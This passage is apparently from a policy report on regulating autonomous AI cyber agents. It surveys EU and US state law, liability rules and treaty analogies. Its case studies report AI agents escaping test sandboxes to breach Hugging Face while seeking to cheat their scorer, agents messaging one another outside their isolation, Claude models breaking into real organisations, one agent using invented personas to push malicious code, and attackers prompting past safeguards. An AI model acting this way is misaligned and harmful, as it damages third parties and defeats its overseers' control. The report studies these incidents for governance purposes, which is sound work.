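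The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers kept that date when they postponed other parts of the Act, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Farrell contrasts this with European law on medicines and aircraft, which rarely leaves such decisions to companies, and proposes prior authorisation for models with systemic risk. In the opening case, if A were an EU member, the company could have sold its model to B's cyber command before answering any questions from the Commission.

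The EU AI Act would not bind the cyber command itself. Article 2(3), in the copy of the Act kept by AGORA, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body uses them, so a private contractor hacking for a defence ministry is exempt too. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to banks and to an army still owes its ordinary duties for the model, because the model is not used exclusively for those purposes, but the agent that the army builds on it is exempt.

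The preamble's reason for the military exclusion is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. That division is reasonable if international law does limit state use. But the previous two sections showed that international law leaves open whether an attack like the one on the hospital breaches any rule in peacetime, so the Union's lawmakers assigned state use to a body of law that may not limit it much.

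Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, object that some of the most important autonomous cyber capabilities may emerge in the area the Act covers least. They also think European law relies too heavily on developers. Even if a company trains a model carefully, attackers can use prompts to get past its safeguards, as happened with Claude in 2025. They would put more duties on the organisations that use agents, such as limiting what an agent may access and having a means of suspending it. For states, they want red lines on autonomous operations against hospitals, other civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems, which would cover part of the gap left by Article 2(3).

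### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The three laws share most of their wording, so a developer that complies with one has already done much of what the others require.

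All three state laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm reads the statutes as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer with no American office might therefore be covered, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from it.

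The laws centre on "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian statute, the term includes a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This wording is close to this report's definition of an autonomous cyber agent. It also has the weakness that the Athens participants feared, because an attack may fall outside it if a person was meaningfully supervising, however much harm followed.

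A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and reduces the risks. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. This duty is important for cyber agents because a model can break into a network before its developer releases it.

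Illinois goes furthest, requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers this requirement in detail. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and gives them access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the statute and its own framework, but is not asked to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release.

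| Law | Who owes the main duties | Time to report a serious incident | Start | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
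| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state fines are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that owes the main duties. In all three states, only public authorities can enforce these duties, so the hospital in D could not sue a developer for breaking them.

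The reporting duties are also narrow. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the company probably did not have to report the breach to California. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A model deceiving its own developer also counts if the deception shows a much higher catastrophic risk, but nothing in the published account of the breach suggests that this happened. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the federal government and to state bodies but does not mention foreign governments. A host state that wanted to meet its duty of due diligence would need a better channel.

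Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, criticises the Californian law for stopping at transparency in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group acknowledges that SB 53 legally holds companies to their own commitments. The criticism is fair if the aim is a red line. A company could truthfully report that its model can take over a hardened network, describe its safeguards, and release the model the same day without breaking any of the three laws. The laws do make it easier for others to find out that a line has been crossed, and any later prohibition would need that.

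### How the state laws treat governments

SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from the risks it covers. The original bill did not contain this exclusion, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists it among the exemptions added by amendment. New York and Illinois copied it. A developer in California therefore does not have to assess the risk that an American agency, acting lawfully, will use the developer's model for an autonomous attack that causes a catastrophe.

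The exclusion has limits. The model remains covered, so the developer still has to publish its framework and its other assessments. Unlawful federal operations are not excluded, although the statute leaves open whether "lawful" includes international law, which is the law that would matter to state D. The exclusion also applies only to the federal government. If the developer in the opening case were Californian and B were a foreign state, the risk that B would cause a catastrophe with the model would not be excluded.

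Under another clause, which may matter more in practice, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The Pentagon could therefore set terms that override parts of the Californian law, and the public might never see them because such contracts can be classified.

In two of the states, the law does not cover governments that train their own models. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" by listing individuals, companies and any other "nongovernmental organization", and only a person can be a frontier developer. Illinois uses the same definition. A military laboratory that trained a model on a base in New York would have no obligations under the Act.

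The American state and EU laws give developers duties but give governments that use the models almost none, partly for constitutional reasons. An American state has little power to regulate federal agencies, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members, so legislators may have regulated only what they could control. An international red line modelled on these laws would have the same gap unless negotiators added a separate promise about state conduct. The constitutional limits would not justify leaving that promise out, because national governments can bind themselves.

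### OpenAI's Critical level

Several developers had set capability thresholds before any law required it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for cyber ability. A model is "High" if it removes the main obstacles to large cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

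At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because a model that capable could do damage from inside the laboratory. In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level (*Path to Astra*). It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full functions.

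Under OpenAI's system, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs stricter safeguards, and the company can deploy the model once it judges them adequate. That may well be sensible, because defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. But a red line would keep the model in the laboratory whatever the benefits, so negotiators who adopted a capability threshold would have to decide whether crossing it should require safeguards or prohibit deployment altogether.

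They would also have to decide whether the bar applies to the trained model or to what an ordinary customer can do with it, which the Beijing scientists left open. If it applies to the trained model, OpenAI released a model above the bar on 3 September. The public version may still be below the bar if only what customers can do counts, as long as they can't get around the model's refusals.

OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were adequate. The company deserves some credit for applying the label to its own flagship model, which must have made the release harder. But a rival might not do the same, and two days give an outside regulator little time to check such an important finding. A national authority would need access during training to judge for itself.

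SB 53 gives OpenAI's rules some legal force. As a large frontier developer, OpenAI must follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it if it doesn't. But OpenAI can amend the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A bar of this kind also does not settle who may use the restricted functions. A developer will look for customers it trusts, probably including its own government's cyber agencies. A restriction that keeps a gang away from the strongest tools could therefore leave a deploying state with better access than anyone else. A company can refuse such a customer, but the events of 2026 suggest that refusing may harm the company.

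### Government pressure without a treaty

In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract but refused to give up two limits, on fully autonomous lethal targeting and on domestic mass surveillance, neither of which concerned cyberattacks. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and within hours OpenAI had won a military contract. So a developer can keep a limit that its own government opposes, but the government may be able to find another supplier the same day.

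On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI. *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (Nayyar, 2026) recounts that by the middle of the month his administration had nevertheless placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Because it could not separate Americans from everyone else, it turned both models off for all customers.

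According to press reports cited by Nayyar, the government issued the order because officials were worried about what the models could do and how easily users could talk Fable 5 out of its safeguards. Officials also objected that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China access to Mythos without asking them first. In late June, after Anthropic had worked with the administration on safeguards, the government allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", reportedly more than 100 American companies and government agencies. About a week later, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, so Anthropic could again supply it to all customers.

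The United States needed no treaty or new statute to make Anthropic withdraw its model, and customers around the world lost access whether or not their own governments agreed. This is strong evidence that a host state can make a developer withdraw a closed model quickly, which partly addresses the worry about enforcing a developer-only rule. Withdrawing an open-weight model would be much harder once people had downloaded it.

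The episode is weaker evidence that a host state would use this power to keep a red line. The controls restricted who could have the models. They excluded foreigners first, and American agencies were among the first to regain Mythos. Washington did not consult its allies, and the French president called the controls "strictly nationalist". A rule that keeps the best attack tools inside a country would do little to reassure a state that fears that country's cyber command. China may be moving the same way. Nayyar cites an early July report that Beijing had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

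On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

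The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company wrote the commitments into its published framework, California could fine it for breaking them. A company that falsely advertised compliance might also face a claim for deceiving customers. But the reported commitments concern how companies govern themselves, and they restrict federal agencies' use of the models no more than SB 53 does. As a template for an international agreement, the accord is closest to the "police themselves" proposal that Washington reportedly took to Beijing. Both have the defect that a company can leave when compliance becomes expensive.

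### Who pays when an agent breaks in

States are generally immune from suits in each other's courts, so the hospital in D may find it easier to sue the developer than to sue state B. Whether it could win depends on ordinary national law, and legislators wrote most of that law with human intruders in mind.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on hacking, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They suggest that the Act's provision on reckless damage might apply, because a company that turns off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it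 some connection to the internet may be disregarding a known risk.

The wording they quote poses a difficulty for that argument. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result, so the entry must be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university and military networks. But Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, so a company that meant to keep its agent in a closed test network has a stronger defence. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubted that a prosecution would succeed.

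British law has a similar problem. The Computer Misuse Act covers a person who causes an act "to be done", which could include setting an agent to work, but HSF Kramer thinks prosecutors would struggle to identify what a person did with the required knowledge or intent. The intent requirement is no obstacle if a gang orders an agent to break into the hospital, because its members intend the entry just as they would with older tools.

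A civil claim for negligence does not require proof of intent, but the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. Calo expects foreseeability to become easier to prove now that agents have escaped from tests. AB 316 stops companies from blaming the machine, much as the law of state responsibility does for state B, but it does not make them liable if they took reasonable care.

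Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that is too little. After the July breach, he pointed out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was not careless. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

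Weil points out that a victim suing for negligence must prove the developer omitted a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. With advanced AI, there may be no known precaution that makes the model safe. A developer that does everything its competitors do can then escape liability, even if waiting would have been more reasonable. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, which gives it a reason to look for better safeguards or delay a release. Weil adds that no company could pay for a true catastrophe, so courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to one. Otherwise, companies would take too little care over the worst risks, because bankruptcy limits how much they can lose.

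One objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful models as well as dangerous ones, since a developer would pay for the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. Courts may also refuse to treat software like explosives, because they usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even with reasonable care. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah told the news agency AFP that some people would rather keep the negligence test, under which a developer isn't liable for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

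Strict liability fits an escape from a test, where the developer is also the deployer, much better than it fits deliberate misuse. When B's cyber command attacks the hospital, the developer did not choose the target, and a court may decide that B's decision breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the damage. If the court holds the developer liable anyway, the hospital gets its money, but a private company pays for the deploying state's attack.

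Liability could also make companies less willing to admit what their agents have done. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, and a company that faced automatic damages for every breach it found this way would have a reason to search less thoroughly. Australia is considering protection for companies that report promptly, which would reduce that problem.

Even a well-designed system of damages would differ from a red line, because a company could continue a harmful activity if it expected to earn more than it would have to pay. Weil would accept that result where the benefits exceed the harm, but people who want a limit that applies regardless of the benefits would not.

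## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about who had control

In the opening case, one party builds the model and another attacks with it, so the drafters of a red line can choose which of them to bind. In real incidents, these roles have rarely been so clearly separated. The public record of six cases from 2025 and 2026 is detailed enough to examine who built the model, who set it to work, who could have stopped it and which state had authority over those parties.

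### An American model and a group linked to China

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. A group the company labelled GTG-1002 had directed the agent at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operation got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In an accompanying summary, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

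Human operators chose the targets, and Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, such as to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it or to decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

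Because no human approved each step, Claude was acting as an autonomous cyber agent. A narrower rule might still not cover the campaign. Sisson's proposal would require only that humans start an attack, even on the most sensitive targets, and humans started every attack in this campaign. The group could also argue that its approvals amounted to the "meaningful human oversight" that takes an attack outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Ten minutes spent on four hours of an agent's work is not much oversight, but the group could make that argument under a treaty that used such a phrase without defining it.

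Both the group and Anthropic could stop the agent. The group could have withheld approval at any decision point. Anthropic could close accounts, and it did so over the ten days after it detected the campaign, while it investigated the operation's extent. The injured states could hardly have got a result that quickly from a legal claim against China. But closing the accounts did not necessarily end the intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to some networks to other teams, who might not need Claude. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own model, and the group could try another developer's.

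The United States had jurisdiction over Anthropic, but a developer-only rule with a high capability bar probably would not have covered Claude. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems and new kinds of attack. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Claude did its damage through the speed and volume of its attacks.

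A rule on state conduct would face two other obstacles. First, the intelligence term "state-sponsored" does not establish that China instructed, directed or controlled the operation, which the law of state responsibility requires before a private group's acts can be attributed to a state. Second, the campaign was espionage, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group destroyed or disabled anything. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and governments that constantly spy on one another are unlikely to accept one for AI agents alone. A red line against "attacks" would therefore have to cover data theft explicitly, or the best-known case of suspected state use would fall outside it.

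### The attack Taiwan reported

In the next case, even the developer is harder to identify. On 13 August 2026, after a report in the Financial Times, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* noted that the ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from. Over about four days, the attackers took scores of passwords and personnel records from the justice ministry and probed a nuclear-safety agency for weaknesses, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days*.

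Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month AI driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry described a mixture of manual hacking and help from AI agents "such as Open Claw". Some headlines went further and called the attack autonomous. If people directed most of the work, the attack may not have crossed a red line that covers only autonomous agents.

Open Claw is an agent framework, software that connects a language model to other programs so it can carry out a task step by step. Anyone can download it and connect a model of their choice, so the attackers' use of it does not show whose model they ran. This matters for a developer-only rule because the developer of a closed model could have closed the attackers' account, as Anthropic did in 2025. If the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves, no developer could have intervened, and only Taiwan's defenders or a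 company renting out computers could have interrupted the attack. The framework's makers could not have stopped the attack in either case, and a capability bar for models would not apply to them because they had not trained one.

Either a government agency or a much smaller group could have run the July attack. Chinese involvement is plausible, since Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, according to Al-Monitor, but that figure is not evidence about this particular operation. The tools are also weak evidence of who was responsible. Matt Hartman, an executive at the security investor Merlin Group, noted in SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* that the attackers had used publicly available frameworks and no specially built state tools. *The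 Agentic AI threat cluster*, published by the security company Tenable, reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks separately found one Chinese-speaking individual using the same framework to scan for software flaws.

Taiwan would have trouble using a treaty even if it could name the attacker. It is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not join a worldwide agreement or bring a claim under one. Duties on developers and cloud companies partly avoid this problem, because they restrain attacks on anyone, including people whose government is not a party to the treaty.

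### A state as the developer's customer

GTG-1002 had to get past Anthropic's safeguards, whereas the US National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, apparently had the company's help. In April 2026 Axios' *Scoop* reported that the agency was using Mythos, though it was unclear for what. Most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was using the model for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt it and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which summarised the report, added that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

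The evidence for this is thinner than for the other cases. The newspaper relied on "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* described the same report more weakly, saying the agency had only begun to explore offensive use. None of these accounts identifies an operation or a victim, or states how many of the model's steps a human approves.

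If the reports are right, though, they show how a company could obey a developer-only rule while a state attacked with its model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to around 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release. A regulator enforcing a capability bar would ask for a very similar restriction. Anthropic's restriction kept the model from criminals and most foreign governments, but the NSA still had access to it.

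Anthropic's power to stop an operation is also uncertain. It could recall its engineers, but its ability to switch off the model depends on where the model runs and on an unpublished contract. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk for refusing other military uses, so a second refusal might harm it further. The United States is both the host state and the deploying state here, so it has little reason to enforce a developer rule against its own supplier. Only a US promise about its own conduct, in a states-only or combined rule, would apply to the NSA directly.

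### Companies that ran their own models

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a research model it never meant to release could exploit software flaws. Agents built on these models escaped the closed test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the escape and break-in in a technical report the following month. The agents took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

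METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automated scorer for their test so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no state had deployed them.

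OpenAI had full power over the agents throughout and several chances to use it. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a test run, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It shut the service down, made repairs and resumed cyber testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

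The attack ended without OpenAI's intervention. Many of the agents' runs finished at about the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access the next day. OpenAI connected the breach with its own tests only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it, and halted the tests that day. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. An obligation to be able to switch agents off would have changed little here, since OpenAI already had that ability but the people in charge did not realise they needed to use it.

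The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations, three in all. The earliest intrusions dated from April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems it was not intended for.

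Control was less concentrated in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. A partner company, Irregular, provided the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two firms left the models with internet access, although their instructions stated that they had none. Either company could have checked the connections beforehand or monitored the runs. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible. That is a sensible principle for a treaty too, because if the duty to contain a test passed to whichever contractor ran it, a developer could escape the duty by outsourcing its riskiest work.

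Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after finding signs that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. The kind of behavioural limit described in the article on the OECD's website would aim to make models stop reliably in this situation. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

A rule binding only states would have covered none of these incidents, and a rule binding only developers would have covered them only if it applied before release. The OpenAI model mainly responsible was never going to be a product, and both companies were running models without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic each argued that those safeguards would have blocked or flagged most of the behaviour. Even if they are right, the incidents happened without those safeguards, which weakens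 the objection that regulators should judge a model only in the form that customers receive.

These incidents may not have needed an international rule. The United States had jurisdiction over both developers, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American law could have dealt with most of that breach. Anthropic did not name its three victims or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether any other state had grounds for complaint.

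### A government laboratory as the deployer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in the same month. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing on a simulated network took action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it counted 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs, too small a sample to rank their developers.

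In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented people to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the change. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the cases had caused harm but admitted that several had come close to doing so.

Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but AISI made the decisions that mattered. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester, and had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. It could also stop the runs, and did so within an hour of an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. In some runs the instructions had wrongly led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it had everything it needed and still broke them.

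AISI is part of the British government, so Article 4 attributes its conduct to the United Kingdom. If the malicious code had got through and damaged a hospital in state D, D would not have needed to prove that Britain controlled a proxy. D would still have had to show that Britain had broken an obligation, and Britain would not have broken a red line that banned only intentional attacks.

A developer-only rule would have led to more such tests but would not have applied to them. To enforce a capability bar, governments must test powerful models with the filters off, so developers must give them more dangerous versions than any customer has. AISI concluded afterwards that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and it promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic had neglected much the same precautions. Negotiators who want developers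 to take these precautions would have good reason to require them of government laboratories as well.

### The parties compared

The combined rule would apply wherever either of the other designs does, so the table's last column lists the narrower design that would have covered each case.

| Case | Who built the model | Who set it to work | Who could have stopped it | Which states had jurisdiction | Which design would have applied |
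|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | A group that Anthropic assessed as Chinese state-sponsored | The group; Anthropic, by closing accounts | The United States over the developer; China over the group, if the assessment is right | Developer-only with a low enough bar; states-only if China controlled the group and the rule covered spying |
| Attack on Taiwan, July 2026 | Depends on the model connected to Open Claw | Hackers overseas | The hackers; the developer, if the model was closed; perhaps a cloud company | Taiwan over the targets; origin not disclosed | Depends on the model and the attackers |
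| Reported NSA use of Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | The NSA | The NSA; Anthropic's power is unclear | The United States over both | States-only, if the agents attack autonomously |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI; Hugging Face, by cutting access | The United States | Developer-only, if it covers internal tests |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | The United States over Anthropic; victims' countries not disclosed | Developer-only, if it covers internal tests |
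| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the two models that misbehaved | AISI | AISI | The United Kingdom over AISI; the United States over the developers | States-only, if it covers unintended attacks |

In the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's tests, the developer was also the deployer. These are among the best-documented cases, and a red line that bound only states would have missed all of them. They support binding developers, provided that their duties begin when they first run a capable model and not when they sell it. The AISI and NSA rows support binding states as well, since a state body was in charge in one and reportedly is in the other, so a rule that bound only one group would not cover every case in the table.

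### Where the evidence came from

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from developers' own logs. Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring how people used Claude, and found its test incidents by rereading old transcripts. The two victims it reached about the tests had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face detected its own breach, but the two companies could establish that they were investigating the same event only after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its files.

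A developer rule could turn this habit into a duty by requiring companies to keep such logs and show them to an inspector. A cyber command seems less likely to accept the same duty. AISI showed that a state body can publish an account of its own failure, but its job is to test models and report what they do, and its agents had caused no known damage. An intelligence agency that published its logs would reveal its targets and methods.

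Even the most thorough outside inquiry depended on the company it was investigating. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the result. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators could look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, though almost everything it read was from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's response and safeguards, so most of what is known about the warnings of May and June comes from OpenAI.

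METR said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the text. It also acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It had no access to the research model that did most of the damage. Shortly before agreeing to the inquiry, METR had argued that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A treaty could give inspectors those powers without a company's invitation.

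### What stays out of public view

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report and the Medicare breach have since added to the count, but they also involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Other developers may contain their tests better, may not have looked for intrusions, or may have looked and not disclosed what they found. Anthropic found intrusions dating back to April only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, so the cluster of cases in July partly reflects when people started checking.

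Claims about states are weaker still. Anthropic assessed with "high confidence" that China sponsored GTG-1002, but its public report does not set out the evidence for the link. Anthropic may well be right, since it could see the accounts and the targets. But no court has examined the claim, and a government accused of crossing a red line would demand more evidence than a company's assessment. Taiwan's ministry did not publicly name a state.

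Secret use by states is almost certainly under-counted. The public learned of the NSA's work with Mythos from anonymous sources, in a country with a free press and during an open dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Similar arrangements in China or Russia would be much less likely to leak. If a cyber command runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no log of the operation. The victim might find traces of an intruder, as Taiwan did, without being able to prove who sent the intruder or whether a person was choosing the steps.

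## How earlier treaties divided duties between states and companies

Governments have written treaties on launching satellites, making toxic chemicals, mining the deep seabed and running nuclear reactors, all of which private firms do and which can badly harm people in other countries. The negotiators had to choose between binding states and binding companies, as the drafters of a red line on autonomous cyberattacks must, and they chose differently. In space, a state is responsible for what its companies do, whereas after a nuclear accident the company running the reactor pays and its government has a minor role.

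### Answering for companies in space

In the 1950s and 1960s, the Soviet Union opposed any private activity in space, while the United States expected companies to operate there. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) traces Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to this disagreement. The compromise allowed companies into space on condition that governments took responsibility for them.

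Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear "international responsibility" for their national activities in space, including those of "non-governmental entities" (United Nations, 2002). They must also authorise private operators and supervise them continually. The International Institute of Space Law's *Responsibility in Space Law* interprets the article as attributing the acts of private operators to the state. States created this special rule by treaty, and the general rules of attribution contain no equivalent.

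Under a similar rule for AI agents, Australia would not have had to show what American officials knew about OpenAI's tests in the Medicare case, because the United States would have been responsible for the company's agent as if a federal agency had run it. Australia would still have had to identify an obligation that the intrusion broke.

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches it, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. The 1972 Liability Convention develops this rule and makes liability for damage on the ground absolute, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

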